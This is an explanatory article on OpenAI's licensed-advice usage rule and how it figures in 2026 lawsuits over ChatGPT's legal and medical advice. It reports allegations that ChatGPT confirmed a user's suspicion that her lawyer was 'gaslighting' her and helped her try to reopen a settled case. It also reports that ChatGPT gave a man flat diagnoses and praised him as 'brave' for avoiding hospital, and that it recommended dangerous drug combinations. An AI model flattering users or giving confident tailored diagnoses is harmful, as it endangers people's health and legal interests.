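The false claim persisted after all of these corrections. On January 7, Bove (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor* that OpenAI had changed its policies in November "to walk back ChatGPT's ability to give medical advice". In the next paragraph, Bove quoted the spokesperson's statement that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand health information.

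## Lawsuits and the new wording of 2026

Lawyers tended to read the October 2025 rule as a way for OpenAI to limit its liability. Brenda Leong told Bloomberg Government that the company meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could, so that people who asked ChatGPT for legal or medical advice did so at their own risk. OpenAI did not answer the outlet's question about its intent, so this is an outsider's reading.

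Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer at FisherBroyles, said that to sue for malpractice, a client needs some kind of contract in which the other side agreed to give legal advice. A company might make such an agreement harder to prove by disclaiming that it gives advice and sending users to a licensed professional. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel said OpenAI could use the rule more aggressively, by countersuing a user for breaking its terms. He expected the rule to hurt mainly people who represent themselves in court, because they would keep asking ChatGPT for legal advice.

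Roberts also doubted, with good reason, that the wording would be enough as a defence. A countersuit against someone who sought advice for themselves would work only if "provision" were read broadly enough for that person to have broken the rule. A product liability claim doesn't depend on any agreement to give advice, and a contract with the user offers little defence against a third party who never signed it. Two lawsuits in 2026 cited the rule. An injured user brought one, pleading product liability, and an insurer brought the other over somebody else's use of ChatGPT.

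Baker Donelson agreed that OpenAI was trying to limit its liability. It advised companies that deploy the models to check each product against the new terms, avoid marketing a tool as a source of professional guidance, and have a licensed professional oversee any professional recommendation. It also advised them to update their disclaimers, train their staff, and have staff keep patient records and privileged documents out of public chatbots. The firm warned that a health tool that interprets clinical information might attract regulatory oversight.

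Most of this was already good advice for companies using the API before October. Baker Donelson was less exact when it described the policy revisions as notifying users that the output is no substitute for professional advice. That notice is in the Terms of Use, not in the licensed-advice rule.

### Nippon Life and legal advice

In early 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. According to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, Graciela Dela Torre had settled a dispute with Nippon over disability benefits in January 2024 and later asked her attorney to reopen it.

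*GPT, Esquire*, an article from Georgetown's law school, recounts what followed. The attorney explained that she had signed away further claims and the court had dismissed the case permanently. Dela Torre uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and it answered that she was. She fired her attorneys and, with ChatGPT's help, tried to reopen the case herself through 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena. In February 2025, a judge refused to reopen it. She then began a new lawsuit and filed dozens more documents, according to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters.

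Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break her settlement, and helping her abuse the court process. It wants an injunction barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law* reports that Nippon also wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI replied that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever".

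The licensing claim depends on what counts as practising law, which American states define differently. In 2014, according to Bloomberg Government, South Carolina's supreme court cleared LegalZoom, a website that sells legal documents. The court reasoned that helping customers fill in forms with their own information was not legal advice. ChatGPT allegedly went further by assessing a lawyer's advice to a particular client and then helping her act against it.

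Nippon uses the October 2025 rule as evidence against OpenAI. PYMNTS reports its argument that OpenAI first barred users from relying on ChatGPT for legal advice that month. The National Law Review explains the inference that OpenAI recognised the risk but responded with a disclaimer instead of building safeguards into the system. Karan Singhal's assurance that model behaviour had not changed fits that argument.

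The National Law Review and Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* wrongly place the policy change in October 2024, a month for which OpenAI's changelog has no entry. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* gives October 29, 2025, and quotes the rule that took effect that day. The year matters because a change in October 2024 would mean that OpenAI had acknowledged the danger before the judge turned Dela Torre down and before she started the second lawsuit. The actual change came more than eight months after the judge's decision.

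The claim that OpenAI previously had no restriction is correct for ordinary ChatGPT users in 2024 and most of 2025, but in 2023 the licensed-advice rule applied to every user. OpenAI might cite that earlier rule to show that it had addressed the risk. Nippon could answer that OpenAI lifted the restriction for the public in January 2024, the month Dela Torre settled.

OpenAI could also object that a later precaution proves little about earlier fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using later precautions to prove negligence, culpable conduct or a product defect. *Designed to Cross* relies less on the policy change. It treats the dispute as a matter of product liability and argues that OpenAI invited people to rely on ChatGPT by advertising that it could pass the bar exam, but did not design it to make that reliance safe.

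### ChatGPT Health and the Winters lawsuit

OpenAI meanwhile moved further into medicine. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which it said would help people feel "more informed, prepared and confident" in navigating their health, according to Fox News. Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data. Rock Health's *Doctor Who?* notes that OpenAI describes the product as supporting professional care, not replacing it.

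The launch did not breach the licensed-advice rule, because the Usage Policies bind OpenAI's customers and not OpenAI. But it made information harder to separate from advice. Someone who connects their blood tests presumably wants to know what the results mean for them, and a useful answer is almost necessarily tailored to them.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. His case concerns GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, and events before both ChatGPT Health and the October 2025 rule. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes a gradual change in ChatGPT's answers to him. In October 2024 he asked why part of his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025 it was giving him a daily dosing schedule for supplements and reminding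 him less often to consult a provider.

In June 2025 Winters began having severe dizzy spells. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in a recliner. When he said that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called him "incredibly brave". On July 13, clots in both lungs nearly killed him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous" hours earlier, and his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause of the clots.

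The plaintiff's lawyers chose which messages to quote, but if these excerpts are representative, ChatGPT gave the kind of flat diagnosis that OpenAI's Model Spec marks as a violation. The excerpts do include some mentions of professional help, such as seeing a neurologist.

The complaint includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, which avoid Davis's point about malpractice contracts. It also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence under section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code. Another claim relies on section 4999.9, which bars AI systems from suggesting that a licensed human is providing the care. That claim has a timing problem, since the complaint itself says the section took effect on January 1, 2026, almost six months after the embolism. Its examples are also mostly about ChatGPT's confident tone, while the section concerns a "term, letter,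 or phrase" that implies a licence.

The Usage Policies play a small part in the complaint. It alleges that before October 29, 2025, OpenAI prohibited users from giving medical advice to others through ChatGPT, and that the revision "explicitly prohibited" them from using it to receive personalised advice. Both claims are inaccurate. The earlier restriction applied to people who built tools, and the October text refers to the "provision" of advice and never mentions receiving it. The second claim is also odd for a plaintiff to make, because it would mean that any later user in Winters' position was breaching the contract.

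Winters asks the court to order "hard-coded refusals" for questions about diagnosis and treatment. The viral posts had wrongly said OpenAI was already doing something close to this. He also wants OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe.

The complaint cites a *Nature Medicine* study by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. They gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, for a total of 960 responses. According to the complaint, the tool missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. The study is a better guide to the tool's reliability than one man's conversations, although written cases leave out the follow-up questions and extra details of a real exchange.

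OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it in place of medical care. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026) reproduces an extract in which he added that AI can help people organise their questions and prepare for appointments, and that blaming chatbots alone for such mishaps is misguided. He did not cite the Usage Policies in that extract.

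Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes an earlier suit in which a family likewise accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. The family claims that ChatGPT recommended increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs to their son Sam. They also argue that such tailored advice went against the safety measures the company uses to assess its own models.

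### The state attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. But *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states shared counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical.

Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) lists dangerous medical advice among the allegations, alongside encouraging delusions and self-harm. The Iowa petition cites parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe before he died from it (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). Florida had made a similar allegation about medical advice in June, in a suit that EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarises.

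The states rely on consumer protection law, so they mainly have to show that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. They can win without proving that it practised medicine. The Usage Policies do not feature in the press accounts of these suits. In principle, a state could cite the licensed-advice rule as a sign that OpenAI knew of the risk, and OpenAI could cite it as a warning to users.

The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT operates, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). In Xinhua's account, Pusateri's reply discussed age-specific protections such as parental controls and break reminders, but not medical advice. California's attorney general filed another suit in November over safety claims that KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes as deceptive.

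No judgment has been reported in the Nippon, Winters or state suits, so the accounts of ChatGPT's responses are still the plaintiffs' allegations.

### The November 2026 wording

OpenAI announced another version of the Usage Policies on October 21, 2026, and it took effect on November 20. The licensed-advice rule now covers "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence. The exception for appropriate involvement by a licensed professional remains, and OpenAI still does not define "appropriate". OpenAI removed the words "such as legal or medical advice", though the rule plainly still covers both. It also added that users may not "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials or authorization".

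This settles most of what was unclear about the three cases:

- The person who asks ChatGPT about their own rash is outside the rule. They are not building or offering a tool, and they are not advising anyone else.
- The clinic is still covered, whether it uses the API or a custom GPT, and still needs a licensed professional's involvement. It must now also avoid presenting the software as, say, a board-certified dermatologist.
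- The user who passes on ChatGPT's recommendation about a friend's eviction notice is no longer covered, because forwarding an answer is not offering a tool. If the same user made a custom GPT to advise all the tenants in the building, the rule would apply.

The rule's scope is again roughly what it was between January 2024 and October 2025, when it restricted builders but not ordinary users. The main difference is that makers of custom GPTs keep the exception they gained in the 2025 rewrite.

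The new wording also weakens the liability argument lawyers made about the old wording. OpenAI can no longer accuse people who sought advice for themselves of breaking the licensed-advice rule, so the countersuit Roberts imagined would need another basis. OpenAI's Terms of Use still include a clause against relying on output as a substitute for professional advice. Businesses that offer advice tools remain exposed under both documents.

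OpenAI's summaries of the update did not explicitly mention that the line on licensed advice, which was behind the previous year's panic, no longer applied to ordinary users. The changelog entry and the help page, *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026), both cover training other models on OpenAI's outputs, protections for young people, high-stakes uses, national security, and companies that resell access to the models. The phrase "requirements for high-stakes uses" more naturally describes the high-stakes automation rule, which OpenAI revised at the same time, though it could be stretched to include the change to licensed advice.

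The revised automation rule now covers high-stakes "actions" as well as decisions. OpenAI's examples include transactions and submissions, which AI agents can now make themselves. A tool that filed court motions without anyone checking them would fall under this rule even if nobody considered its output advice. OpenAI also now introduces the list of sensitive areas with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive.

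### State laws and the credentials line

The new sentence about credentials resembles a California law. Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 1, 2026, bars developers and deployers of AI from using terms that falsely suggest a healthcare licence. The bill created section 4999.9, on which the Winters complaint relies.

California's law and OpenAI's new sentence overlap only in part. The law applies only to healthcare, so a chatbot that posed as a certified accountant would break OpenAI's rule but not the law. Part of the law covers suggesting that a licensed human is giving the advice, while OpenAI's sentence covers claiming credentials for the AI itself. An app that introduced itself as "Dr. Lee" would probably violate both. The law also applies to OpenAI as a developer, but the Usage Policies do not, so if ChatGPT told a user unprompted that it was a physician, the new sentence would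 give that user no claim against the company.

OpenAI has not said why it added the sentence. It must have known of the California law by then, because Winters had invoked it against the company in July. That makes a connection plausible, but OpenAI may equally have wanted to stop a common form of deception without any particular statute in mind.

Other states regulate the advice itself. Baker Donelson describes a 2025 Illinois law that prohibits therapy through AI unless a licensed professional delivers it, and forbids chatbots from making treatment recommendations on their own. Nevada and Utah also prohibit or strictly regulate AI therapy. These laws can be stricter than OpenAI's rule. For example, if a psychologist reviewed a sample of a therapy app's conversations each week, OpenAI might accept that as appropriate involvement, but Illinois might still consider the app unlawful.
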